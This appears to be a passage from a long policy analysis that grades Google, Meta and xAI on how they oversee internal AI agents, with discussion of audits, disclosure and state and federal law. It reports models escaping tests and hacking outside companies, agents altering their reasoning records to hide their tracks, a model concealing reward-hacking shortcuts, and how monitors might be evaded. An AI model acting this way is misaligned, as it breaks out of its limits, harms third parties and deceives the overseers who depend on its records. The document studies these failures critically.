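Guidelight could have given Google one extra point each for logging, monitor efficacy and gated actions because the roadmap describes good plans for them. That would have raised Google's average to 2.00, a C on the usual grade-point scale, without any change in how Google supervised its agents. Guidelight was right not to do this. A better solution is to list stated plans and implemented safeguards separately, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2025. Readers could then see that Google was ahead on plans but behind on safeguards.

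A written plan counts directly towards the containment score, but a 2 still seems about right. Shah and Flynn explain how a monitor would block an action, but not who would decide whether a misbehaving model stays in use, or what evidence would allow it to return. Google's plan is more developed than OpenAI's was in August, but OpenAI scored higher because it had actually stopped its models, and Google had no comparable public record.

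### The Gemini intrusions

In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' servers in May. Irregular, an outside security firm, was testing the models' hacking abilities when they got onto the open internet. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the accident to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner, much like the one in Anthropic's tests. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information from the systems it entered. If so, Gemini did less damage than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which took credentials, code or user data.

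The public learned of the intrusions about four months after they happened, when The Wall Street Journal reported them. Google confirmed the details only after that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed intrusions of their own, so Google had several opportunities to come forward when doing so would have attracted less attention than usual.

A four-month gap can reflect slow detection, slow disclosure or both. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google kept the matter quiet for months, which suggests that much of the delay came after the company knew. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Google's monitors are slow. It is stronger evidence that the public record Guidelight had to use was incomplete, since it contained nothing about an incident that was already about three months old at the cut-off.

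The case does expose a gap in coverage, because Google designed the roadmap for AI it deploys internally, and an outside firm ran the models in this test. A monitor built into Google's internal coding agents might not have covered what Gemini was doing. Google could close this gap by requiring partners to run an approved monitor during their tests, or at least to send Google the records promptly. This seems especially worthwhile for hacking tests, where the partner asks the model to attack something.

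Prompt records would still have come too late to prevent the intrusions. Google's own plan lists major cyberattacks among the actions a company must block in real time. Google published that advice in June, a few weeks after its models entered the three companies' servers.

### What had changed by October

Google next gave a substantial account of its safeguards on 13 October, eight weeks after the cut-off, alongside a new model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes AI control among the model's safeguards, in a section that covers monitoring and prevention. This is a modest step from plan to practice, because control is now a regular part of the documentation for a major model. The section is about a page long, while the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse is about ten pages.

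Google also ran tests designed to tempt Argon into sabotaging safety monitoring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not do so, but that in rare cases during training it tried to earn a good score without doing the work properly.

The first result is encouraging but limited. Shah and Farquhar say their team builds such tests from real situations in which it has used its models, so that a model is less likely to realise it is being tested. They doubt the method would catch a very competent schemer, and see it mainly as a way to catch early ones. Their team has also found that models may behave worse when they recognise a test, because they think it is about strategic skill. Recognising a test can therefore distort the results in either direction.

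These tests also measure only what the model tends to do. To show what would happen if the model tried to sabotage the monitoring, Google would have to run the drills it describes in the roadmap and publish how often its defences held.

### A training error that hid shortcuts

The most useful part of Google's October account may be its description of a mistake. Developers often penalise shortcuts during training, such as coding models altering a test so that a broken program passes. In one training run, Google accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning.

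A model can avoid that kind of penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. According to Dragan and Popa, shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so at least part of the apparent improvement came from the model not mentioning shortcuts it still took.

If a company's monitor flagged shortcuts only when the model wrote about them, 100 flags a week before training would have fallen to 39 afterward. The people responsible might reasonably conclude that training had made the model more honest, and might even relax the monitoring. Google could see what had really happened only because it could also identify shortcuts the model didn't mention, presumably from the model's actions or finished work.

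The error also weakens the assurance companies gave METR that they did not intentionally train the reasoning to look legible. A company could honestly say the same about hidden shortcuts and still have caused the problem by accident. Companies would offer more reassurance by explaining how they check their training runs for such mistakes and how often they find one.

Like METR, Shah and Farquhar expect written reasoning to be informative on hard tasks, because a model needs it to solve them. But a model may not need to write down that it is cheating. Many shortcuts are tempting because they are easy, and a model can leave an easy step unexplained while the rest of its reasoning stays readable.

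Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy is sound, since a company that punishes a model for admitting misbehaviour will probably get fewer admissions. But developers have to leave alone some reasoning they would rather not see, and a mistake in the training code can still penalise a model's reasoning by accident.

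This is a problem for the roadmap, because Google plans to depend less on written reasoning only once it measures an increase in its models' ability to evade monitors. In the training run, a misplaced penalty made the reasoning less informative. That could have happened without the model becoming more capable, so a test of its abilities might have shown no reason to move to the next level. Google could guard against this by regularly comparing what its agents write with what they do, at every level of capability, and by strengthening its monitoring as soon as unmentioned shortcuts increase.

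## What did the study find at Meta and xAI?

Meta earned four of the 30 available points, an average of 0.67, and received the only F in the study. xAI earned five points, an average of 0.83, and received a D−. The difference comes from the containment plan, for which Guidelight gave xAI a 1 and Meta a 0.

| | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | F | D− |
| Average score | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Containment plan (out of 5) | 0 | 1 |
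| Other five practices together (out of 25) | 4 | 4 |
| Took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report | Yes | No |

Each company earned four points across the other five practices, so it must have scored zero on at least one. Monitor efficacy is a likely candidate, because Google, Meta and xAI earned only two points combined on it. The three did best on third-party review, with four points combined.

The letter grades exaggerate the gap between Meta and xAI. On the usual grade-point scale, a D− is worth 0.7, which Meta missed by 0.03. If one more paragraph in Meta's documents had earned a point, the two companies would have tied.

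### What Meta told METR

Much of what the public knows about how Meta controls its internal agents comes from Meta's disclosures to METR. METR found that the four companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour and varied in quality. But this finding is weak evidence about Meta in particular, since its monitors could be the best or the worst of the four.

A scorer would want to know roughly what share of agents' sessions Meta records, and which kinds of work it leaves out, to justify a 2 or a 3 for logging. The scorer could not count anything Meta had told METR about this in private.

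Taking part in METR's examination probably helped Meta's score for third-party review, because METR looked at monitoring as well as models. But Meta scored no higher on these five practices than xAI, which METR did not examine. Meta's own publications apparently gave the scorers less information than xAI's did. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) partly supports this. It gave Meta a D− for information sharing, the lowest grade among eight companies, and xAI a C, though those grades cover ten indicators and aren't specifically about internal agents.

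Guidelight graded safeguards that the public could verify, and Meta could have raised its score by publishing some of what it had already told METR. Still, Meta finished below a company that had not opened itself to METR, which may seem unfair and could make other companies less willing to take part in such reviews.

### Meta's framework and loss of control

Meta's safety policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, does cover loss of control. Meta added it to the dangers it tests new models for, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats, according to *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, AllMind's summary of the company's announcement. Meta reported that it had tested its then-new model, Muse Spark, extensively and was monitoring it live. It found no evidence of autonomous capabilities that would create a loss-of-control risk.

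The argument is that a model that can't act alone for long or evade the people in charge of it can't escape their control, however badly it behaves, so an elaborate containment plan would be wasted effort. This is convincing for weak models, and testing for dangerous abilities is a sensible way to decide when a company needs stricter safeguards.

It is less convincing for the models that companies were using in 2026. METR concluded that internal agents at the four companies, taken together, plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment in February and March. Both findings can be true if Meta counts only something much more serious as loss of control, such as a model that people could no longer shut down. Meta could then truthfully report no loss-of-control risk even if its agents were able to run for a while without permission.

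The argument also doesn't cover ordinary accidents. The Anthropic agent that deleted a large number of jobs needed access to a computing cluster but no unusual autonomy. Logging and gates protect against that kind of harm too, so a company needs them even if its models would be very bad at escaping.

Timing is also a problem, because Meta can only find out that a model has a dangerous ability once the model exists, and by then its engineers may already be using it. If Meta then needed three months to build a gate for high-risk actions, for example, it would have to stop using the model internally for that time or run it without the gate. Preparing the safeguards early would take some engineering time but would avoid that choice.

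The Future of Life Institute gave both Meta and xAI a D+ for their safety frameworks in December 2025. It considered the frameworks a meaningful step, but limited in scope, measurability and independent oversight. Meta has since added loss of control to its framework, which widens the scope but doesn't by itself make the commitments easier to measure or let outsiders check them.

Vague commitments are especially unhelpful in a containment plan because the staff on duty need to know what to do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final say or a veto. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let them justify keeping a dangerous model in use because a competitor has one that is just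 as dangerous.

### The break-in during an outside test

On 5 August 2026, 13 days before Guidelight's cut-off, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm it used for the test, inadvertently gave the model access to the internet. The model then exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

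The Information first reported the incident in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta had already released the model. It also changed the other company's internal systems.

Two days after the disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the model had left an environment meant to be isolated and pursued external systems nobody had told it to target (Blunt Rochester, 2026). Irregular denied that the model had escaped its test environment or done anything sophisticated.

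Irregular's description seems fairer on the escape, since its own mistake had left the connection open. But a simple attack can do as much damage as a sophisticated one, and this one altered a real company's systems. The exercise was a "capture the flag" test, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden information. The testers wanted the model to attack something, so the break-in is better evidence that it attacked the wrong target than that it had hostile aims of its own. Meta did not say in August whether the model had recognised the target as real. This matters because some of Anthropic's models, in later experiments, carried on despite signs that they had reached real systems.

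Meta learned of the break-in from Irregular. According to Gold, Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Google confirmed its own case in September, so three of the five companies in Guidelight's study had intrusions during tests with the same partner. A shared supplier can spread one mistake across several companies. The arrangement also makes it easy for the developer and tester each to assume the other is watching.

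Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not been monitoring their models in real time and that they took so long to notice the unusual behaviour (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). In Meta's case, some of this criticism should go to Irregular, which ran the test, but Meta chose Irregular and could have insisted on live monitoring.

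Cutting off the internet completely is not always an option. A source familiar with the incident told Gold that some test environments deliberately allow limited internet access to imitate real threats. In those tests, a person or software has to separate permitted connections from forbidden ones while the model is working.

The break-in probably had little direct effect on Meta's grade, because Guidelight did not score incidents separately. But it shows that Meta could miss serious misbehaviour by one of its models until someone else pointed it out.

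### What Meta changed afterwards

In its August statements, Meta promised to investigate and publish a full retrospective, but named no change to its own safeguards. Irregular said no issues remained open and that it was writing a paper on how to contain models during such tests.

Senator Blunt Rochester asked Meta for much more by 7 September. The questions included whether staff had monitored the test in real time, which automated systems should have stopped the model if they had not, and what Meta had changed since. The senator also asked how the controls on models used inside Meta differ from those on the versions its customers use. A detailed public answer to that last question would have been very useful to Guidelight, though the deadline fell almost three weeks after the cut-off. Meta does not appear to have published a reply.

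Meta's retrospective also disappointed at least one reader. Ball (2026) complained on 16 September in *This Week In AI Docs*, a newsletter on AI documentation, that Meta had written only 15 words about the website its model had breached. Outsiders can't judge how serious the break-in was without knowing what the model changed and how long it had access, though there can be good reasons to say little about a victim, such as protecting its privacy.

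Meta has described other safeguards since August, mostly for its products. According to *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), published on 2 September, Meta held back the model's most intensive reasoning mode until it had finished additional safety testing. Meta was therefore willing to delay part of a release for safety, but the delay applied to customers, and the announcement did not indicate that Meta's own staff also had to wait.

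In October, Meta set out safeguards for agents that act on a user's behalf (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). Muse Wonder is a family of models that help agents remember details and work through complex tasks, including coding and research. Meta could use the same safeguards on its internal agents, but outsiders shouldn't assume that it does. OpenAI, for example, offered customers an automatic reviewer for risky steps but did not apply it to the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

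Meta may have a commercial reason to explain more. It launched a coding agent, Muse Code, the same week it disclosed the break-in, and businesses that buy it have to trust it with their code. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that security was becoming more important to businesses choosing technology partners. But customers will ask mainly about the product, and a company can answer those questions well without revealing how it supervises its own agents.

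Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported on 18 November that Meta's Muse agent had taken actions nobody had asked for. Employees worried that it might be mixing up conversations between different accounts and exposing private data.

These concerns were about what the agent could be doing, so they don't establish that anyone's data leaked. If the employees were right, the fault would matter for internal work too, because an agent that confuses two accounts might carry a secret from one engineer's project into another's. A monitor that checks each session separately could easily miss this, since the secret would look like ordinary text. The monitor would need to track where the information came from. It is encouraging that employees noticed the problem and spoke up, but a company shouldn't have to depend on them to do so.

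### xAI without METR

xAI's absence from METR's report left less evidence about the company and gave it one less way to earn credit for third-party review. Judging by Meta's four points on the five practices other than containment, taking part might not have raised xAI's grade much. The public would have benefited more, since someone outside the company would at least have looked at how xAI monitors its agents.

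xAI does let outsiders test its models. In May 2026, xAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to share unreleased models with the US Department of Commerce, as SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) reports. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests them with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Government testers are more independent of xAI than a paid contractor would be. But they are testing xAI's models, not its controls, so the testing agreement deserves little credit under third-party review.

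xAI also had no intrusion on the public record when Meta disclosed its own. Gold counted Meta as the third major AI company to report one within a few weeks, after OpenAI and Anthropic. This could mean that xAI's models had stayed within their limits. It could also mean that xAI had not looked as hard, since Anthropic found its cases only by searching a large number of old test records. Without knowing what records xAI keeps, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

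xAI's score of 1 for containment is below "limited partial" implementation, so it is a weak basis for preferring xAI to Meta. In July, the Future of Life Institute ranked Meta fourth and xAI seventh on its broader index.

### The graders' earlier criticism of xAI

Guidelight's founders had criticised xAI before their organisation graded it. In May 2026, the month Guidelight launched, Hedley and Adler wrote a report on xAI's safety practices for investors in SpaceX, which owns xAI.

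People who have publicly criticised a company may interpret its vague statements harshly, and may find it awkward to give the company a good grade three months later. Both scorers also work for the organisation that Hedley and Adler founded. But anyone who has written a report on xAI's safety practices should know its public documents well and be less likely to overlook a safeguard.

The scores show little sign of hostility toward xAI. Guidelight gave xAI a point for containment, when a zero would have left it tied with Meta on an F. This doesn't rule out bias, since xAI might have deserved more than five points in total, but xAI could test that by pointing to published safeguards that the scorers missed.

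## Do low grades show weak oversight or only limited disclosure?

Guidelight accepts that a low grade could mean either that a company has few safeguards or that it has published little about them. A thorough containment plan that only staff can read scores zero, the same as having no plan.

A company's silence about a safeguard is still some evidence that it doesn't have one, and how strong that evidence is depends on how readily companies publish. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have a containment plan. If 45 of them publish it, only 5 of the 55 silent companies have one, or about 9%. If only 10 publish, 40 of the 90 silent companies have one, or about 44%, close to the 50% an outsider would have assumed at the start.

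This makes Anthropic's zero for containment more telling than Meta's. Anthropic had just published 186 pages on its monitoring, accidents and security, and would probably have mentioned any plan for a misbehaving model there. Meta publishes so little about its internal agents that it would be unsurprising to find no mention of a plan even if it had one. Its F is good evidence that it discloses little, but much weaker evidence that its oversight is poor.

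### What the companies replied

Google declined to say whether it has protocols that it hasn't disclosed, and xAI made no comment. Outsiders can infer almost nothing from Google's refusal. If Google confirmed the protocols it had and declined to discuss the ones it lacked, each refusal would reveal a missing protocol. A company that wants to keep even one safeguard secret therefore has to refuse all such questions. xAI's silence is even harder to interpret, since a company may fail to respond simply because its press office is busy.

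Both companies could have said more without revealing sensitive information. Google could have stated, for example, that a named officer can suspend any internal model and that staff had rehearsed a suspension in the past year. Outsiders could not have checked this immediately, but Google's employees would have known if it was false, and a later investigation could have tested it.

### Reasons to keep a safeguard private

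Security is the most legitimate reason for companies to keep details of their monitoring secret. Someone who knows which records a company checks, and how often, can keep their activity in the records it doesn't check. A future model might do the same if its training data described its monitoring, which is partly why Anthropic left the details of its weaknesses out of its Risk Report.

Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. Describing how a monitor works may reveal how a company trains its models, which competitors could use.

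Companies also have a more self-interested reason to keep their containment plans private, which is legal liability. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. OpenAI already faces a class action alleging that the Hugging Face intrusion broke a Californian law on access to computer data. A plaintiff's lawyer can compare a published containment plan with what staff did during an incident, and any difference will look bad in court. Keeping the plan private gives limited protection, though, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal documents.

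These reasons are convincing for only some facts. Publishing a monitor's exact rules, or the attacks it missed last month, could help an attacker. Publishing the share of sessions a company logs would help an attacker much less, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures of that kind. Google has not, and security could explain that only if its situation differed from that of its two closest competitors. A company could also publish the date of its last outside review, or the job title of the person who can halt its agents, at little risk.

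Secrecy about safeguards is harder to accept when people outside the company bear the risk, because they can't rely on a safeguard they have no way to check. A business that distrusts Google's agents can buy from another company, but Hugging Face had no such choice in July. It had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and could not have known that OpenAI was running the test without its usual monitors.

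### Signs that some gaps are real

The broadest public claim that safeguards are missing, rather than just unpublished, came from Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who spoke about undeployed internal safeguards at a briefing on 29 September. According to Gioino, Chan also said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and that running them with their cyber safeguards off was "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents, though he didn't name any.

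Chan wrote a paper with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the future risk that AI could rapidly speed up its own development. Chan may not have learned much about the companies' current controls while working on it.

The companies have confirmed part of the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they had run the models involved in the summer's intrusions without safeguards they use elsewhere. This confirms it for dangerous tests, where some protections may be turned off on purpose. Better evidence about ordinary work comes from two gaps that neither company had a reason to invent. An Anthropic employee whose activity was not logged had an agent that deleted a large number of jobs, and OpenAI admitted in August that it had not monitored all its training runs.

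The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned about the cybersecurity of the company's models months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and that OpenAI ignored them. Duball recounts that, according to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives pressed for faster testing of models, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. The emails are valuable because they weren't written for the public, but they concern only one company and mainly a decision about speed.

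In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources thought the gap between what AI can do and what people can control was widening dangerously fast. That is a lot of sources for a story of this kind, but worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. An employee can also believe that control is falling behind even at a company that logs everything and tests its monitors every week. The report is therefore stronger evidence for concern about the industry's direction than for any particular score.

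Disclosures made after Guidelight's cut-off offer a rough test of the objection. If secrecy explained most of the low scores, these disclosures should have revealed good safeguards that were already running in August. They revealed a few, such as Anthropic's pauses in its riskier training, which it described on 31 August. But they mostly revealed gaps, such as OpenAI's unfinished protocol for misaligned models and the internal use that Anthropic's offline monitoring had not covered. Gioino reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

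The evidence is biased, because companies published much of it to explain accidents, and accidents expose failures. It also covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which got the highest grades, far better than Google, Meta and xAI. Still, if OpenAI and Anthropic had real gaps in the practices where they led the field, it would be surprising if the other three all had complete safeguards and accepted bad publicity to keep them secret. One of them might have, but Meta did not detect its own model's break-in and learned of it from the firm running the test.

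Fuller disclosure would also leave some weaknesses hidden. Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. A company could truthfully report that it logs 99% of its agents' sessions, but those logs would be unreliable if the agents could change them. Outsiders would learn of this only if somebody independent had examined the logging system.

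### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Outside reviewers could settle much of this if companies let them see the controls and publish what they found. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks.

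The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A company can let an evaluator write "the monitoring is weak" but remove the paragraph explaining why. The conclusion is then independent, but readers can't check the reasons for it. This is roughly what happened with METR's November study of Anthropic.

The companies worried mainly that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to competitors. One source told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

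An observer might well prevent leaks, but an engineer who knows that the monitor fails on certain tasks may be less willing to say so while a colleague from another department is taking notes. Evaluators could ask for some private interviews, and SB 53, the California law discussed below, already protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

The rule against working at two companies could make comparisons harder. METR examined four companies in a single exercise covering February and March 2026. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR would have to examine the companies one after another, which would take eight months at two months each. The first company's results would be six months old by the time the last company's were ready. If the rule applied only to individuals, METR would need four separate teams and a way to make sure they applied the same standard.

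Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. This is probably the hardest part of the dispute, because both sides can be acting in good faith. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitor works only because of the way a company trains its models to reason. If the company redacts the training method to protect a trade secret, it also removes the reason to believe that the monitor works.

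Reuters also reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. This can benefit a company even when all the evaluators are qualified, because their verdicts may differ somewhat and the company can invite back whichever was most lenient last time.

Evaluators often have no power even when they find a problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word on whether GPT-5.5 was safe to release. Government and private testers had examined it, but OpenAI did not have to follow their advice. The same would be true of an internal agent, except that the public might not know it existed.

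### AVERI's case for audits

The most developed proposal for solving these problems is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a paper led by the auditing organisation AVERI and published before the summer's incidents. It argues that public transparency can't produce well-founded trust by itself, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and most readers would not know how to interpret them. It therefore proposes that independent experts examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can use, as auditors do with company accounts.

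Steven Adler was one of the paper's 48 authors and co-founded Guidelight four months later, though the paper notes that each listed author does not necessarily endorse every claim in it. It describes assessments based on public information as "valuable but insufficient", which is a fair description of Guidelight's study.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, because a model can do harm without being released. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the second level, the auditor has more access, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at its risks. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.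 An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

For Guidelight's six practices, the second level would already be a large improvement. An auditor with that much access could check a sample of an agent's actions against the logs, or ask for the containment plan and find out whether the staff on duty had read it. A company determined to deceive the auditor might still succeed, but most of the uncertainty about Google, Meta and xAI exists simply because outsiders don't know what oversight those companies have.

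The paper also recommends that findings expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes combining periodic reviews, new reviews after a serious incident, and continuous automated checks. By this standard, Guidelight's grades would have become outdated quickly, because OpenAI announced major changes to its monitoring on the day Guidelight stopped collecting evidence.

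#### Who should pay the auditor?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period. The paper calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

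AVERI's policy of taking credits but no cash reduces the dependence without removing it. Brundage has suggested letting companies pay for audits without choosing their auditors, which would address the experts' concern in the Reuters report more directly. For example, all five companies could pay into a shared fund, with an auditor assigned to each company by lot. The companies would still benefit from keeping the fund small, so someone else would have to set its budget.

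Auditors themselves may need supervision, and the paper proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after auditors failed to stop large accounting frauds. The government would give final approval to the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Building it would take years, and the paper acknowledges that it could become a box-ticking exercise.

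#### A test that kept both sides' secrets

Some of the conflict over secrets may have a technical solution. Evaluators usually test a private model by sending questions to the company's computers, where the company could read them and perhaps train the model on them. The company could instead hand over the model itself, but this almost never happens.

AVERI and Google tried another arrangement in 2026, according to MINT Research. AVERI tested Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, while Google kept its own assets hidden. The arrangement relied on approved redactions in the code and on hardware attestation, in which a computer's chips provide evidence of what software it is running. The technical report, published on 27 August, describes what the pilot could not verify and where outsiders still had to trust Google.

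The pilot tested a model, not Google's controls, but a reviewer could use a similar arrangement to test a company's monitor on staged misbehaviour. The company would not see the cases in advance, the reviewer would not see how the monitor worked, and the public would get a catch rate that neither side could easily manipulate. Gates and containment plans depend more on what people do, so a reviewer would still need to interview staff and watch a drill.

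### What the law requires

Laws could make disclosure less dependent on the companies' goodwill, but none of those closest to this subject requires all six practices.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Practices it bears on most | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Third-party review, containment plan | Companies describe their approach but need not adopt any of the six practices |
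| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Federal AI Kill Switch Act | A bill, introduced on 23 July 2026 | Circuit-breaking, containment plan | A power to shut down does not detect misbehaviour |
| White House Joint Commitment | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Logging, third-party review | No enforcement |

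SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closest to Guidelight's subject. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also cover how the company uses outside assessors and responds to serious incidents. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction.

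The law leaves the content largely to the company. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the law does not include an earlier draft's requirement for independent audits. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that deletes a colleague's jobs falls far below that threshold, even though the same missing log could let something much worse go unnoticed.

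SB 53, which requires companies to publish a framework, had been in force for seven and a half months when Guidelight stopped collecting evidence, but the average score for containment was still 1.2. The requirement did not produce public evidence of the six practices. Companies might have published even less without the law, but its general wording lets them comply without answering Guidelight's questions.

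California's officials may know more than the public does. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state's public records law does not cover these reports, so describing a safeguard in one could not have raised a company's grade.

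A duty to report incidents also covers only those a company notices. A company with poor logging may therefore report fewer incidents than a careful competitor and could appear safer to the state. Requiring companies to report what share of their agents' activity they log would help correct for this, and would add little to the summaries they already send.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows SB 53. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office could ask developers for more detail than their published frameworks give, but the law doesn't require anything of them until it takes effect in January.

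The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. As its name indicates, the bill concerns the ability to shut down AI systems, which is relevant to some of the lowest-scoring practices. Requiring companies to be able to stop their models would have helped in July, when OpenAI found one version of a withdrawn model running after it had shut down the others. It would have helped less on 27 June, when staff could have stopped the test but saw no need to.

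The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. At the end of September, Duball said that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump still opposed federal AI legislation. Congress has tried before to override state AI laws, so even the California and New York rules may not last.

### The White House commitment

On 29 September, the five companies that Guidelight graded and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They agreed to adopt controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. The commitment also sets broad requirements for outside assessment and calls for an independent committee of each company's board to review internal progress reports on the company's controls.

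This goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because the companies have agreed to have controls, not only to describe their approach. The board committee could also be useful. If the OpenAI leaders who handled the July incident did not know what another team had seen in May, regular reports on controls might help such information reach senior leaders. But the reports are internal, so an outsider grading Meta next year would learn little from knowing that its directors had read one.

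President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. In July, Axios had described the companies' voluntary safety system as eroding before governments had a durable replacement, and another voluntary promise doesn't obviously change that. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions open.

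Publishing the commitment was an improvement on how the government had handled the subject in the summer. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others met officials at the White House about a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the framework private, which annoyed smaller AI companies. This secrecy makes the disclosure problem worse, because outsiders can't tell what a company has agreed to do, let alone whether it has done it.

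In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on how governments should regulate them. They found a variety of proposals without clear rules. xAI was not among the five developers they considered most vocal.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also exploring an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The financial authority can inspect its members' records, fine them and expel them, and it answers to a government regulator. An AI body with those powers could check whether a company's unpublished safeguards exist without making them public. If it lacked those powers, it would, like other outside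 organisations, depend on what companies agreed to tell it.
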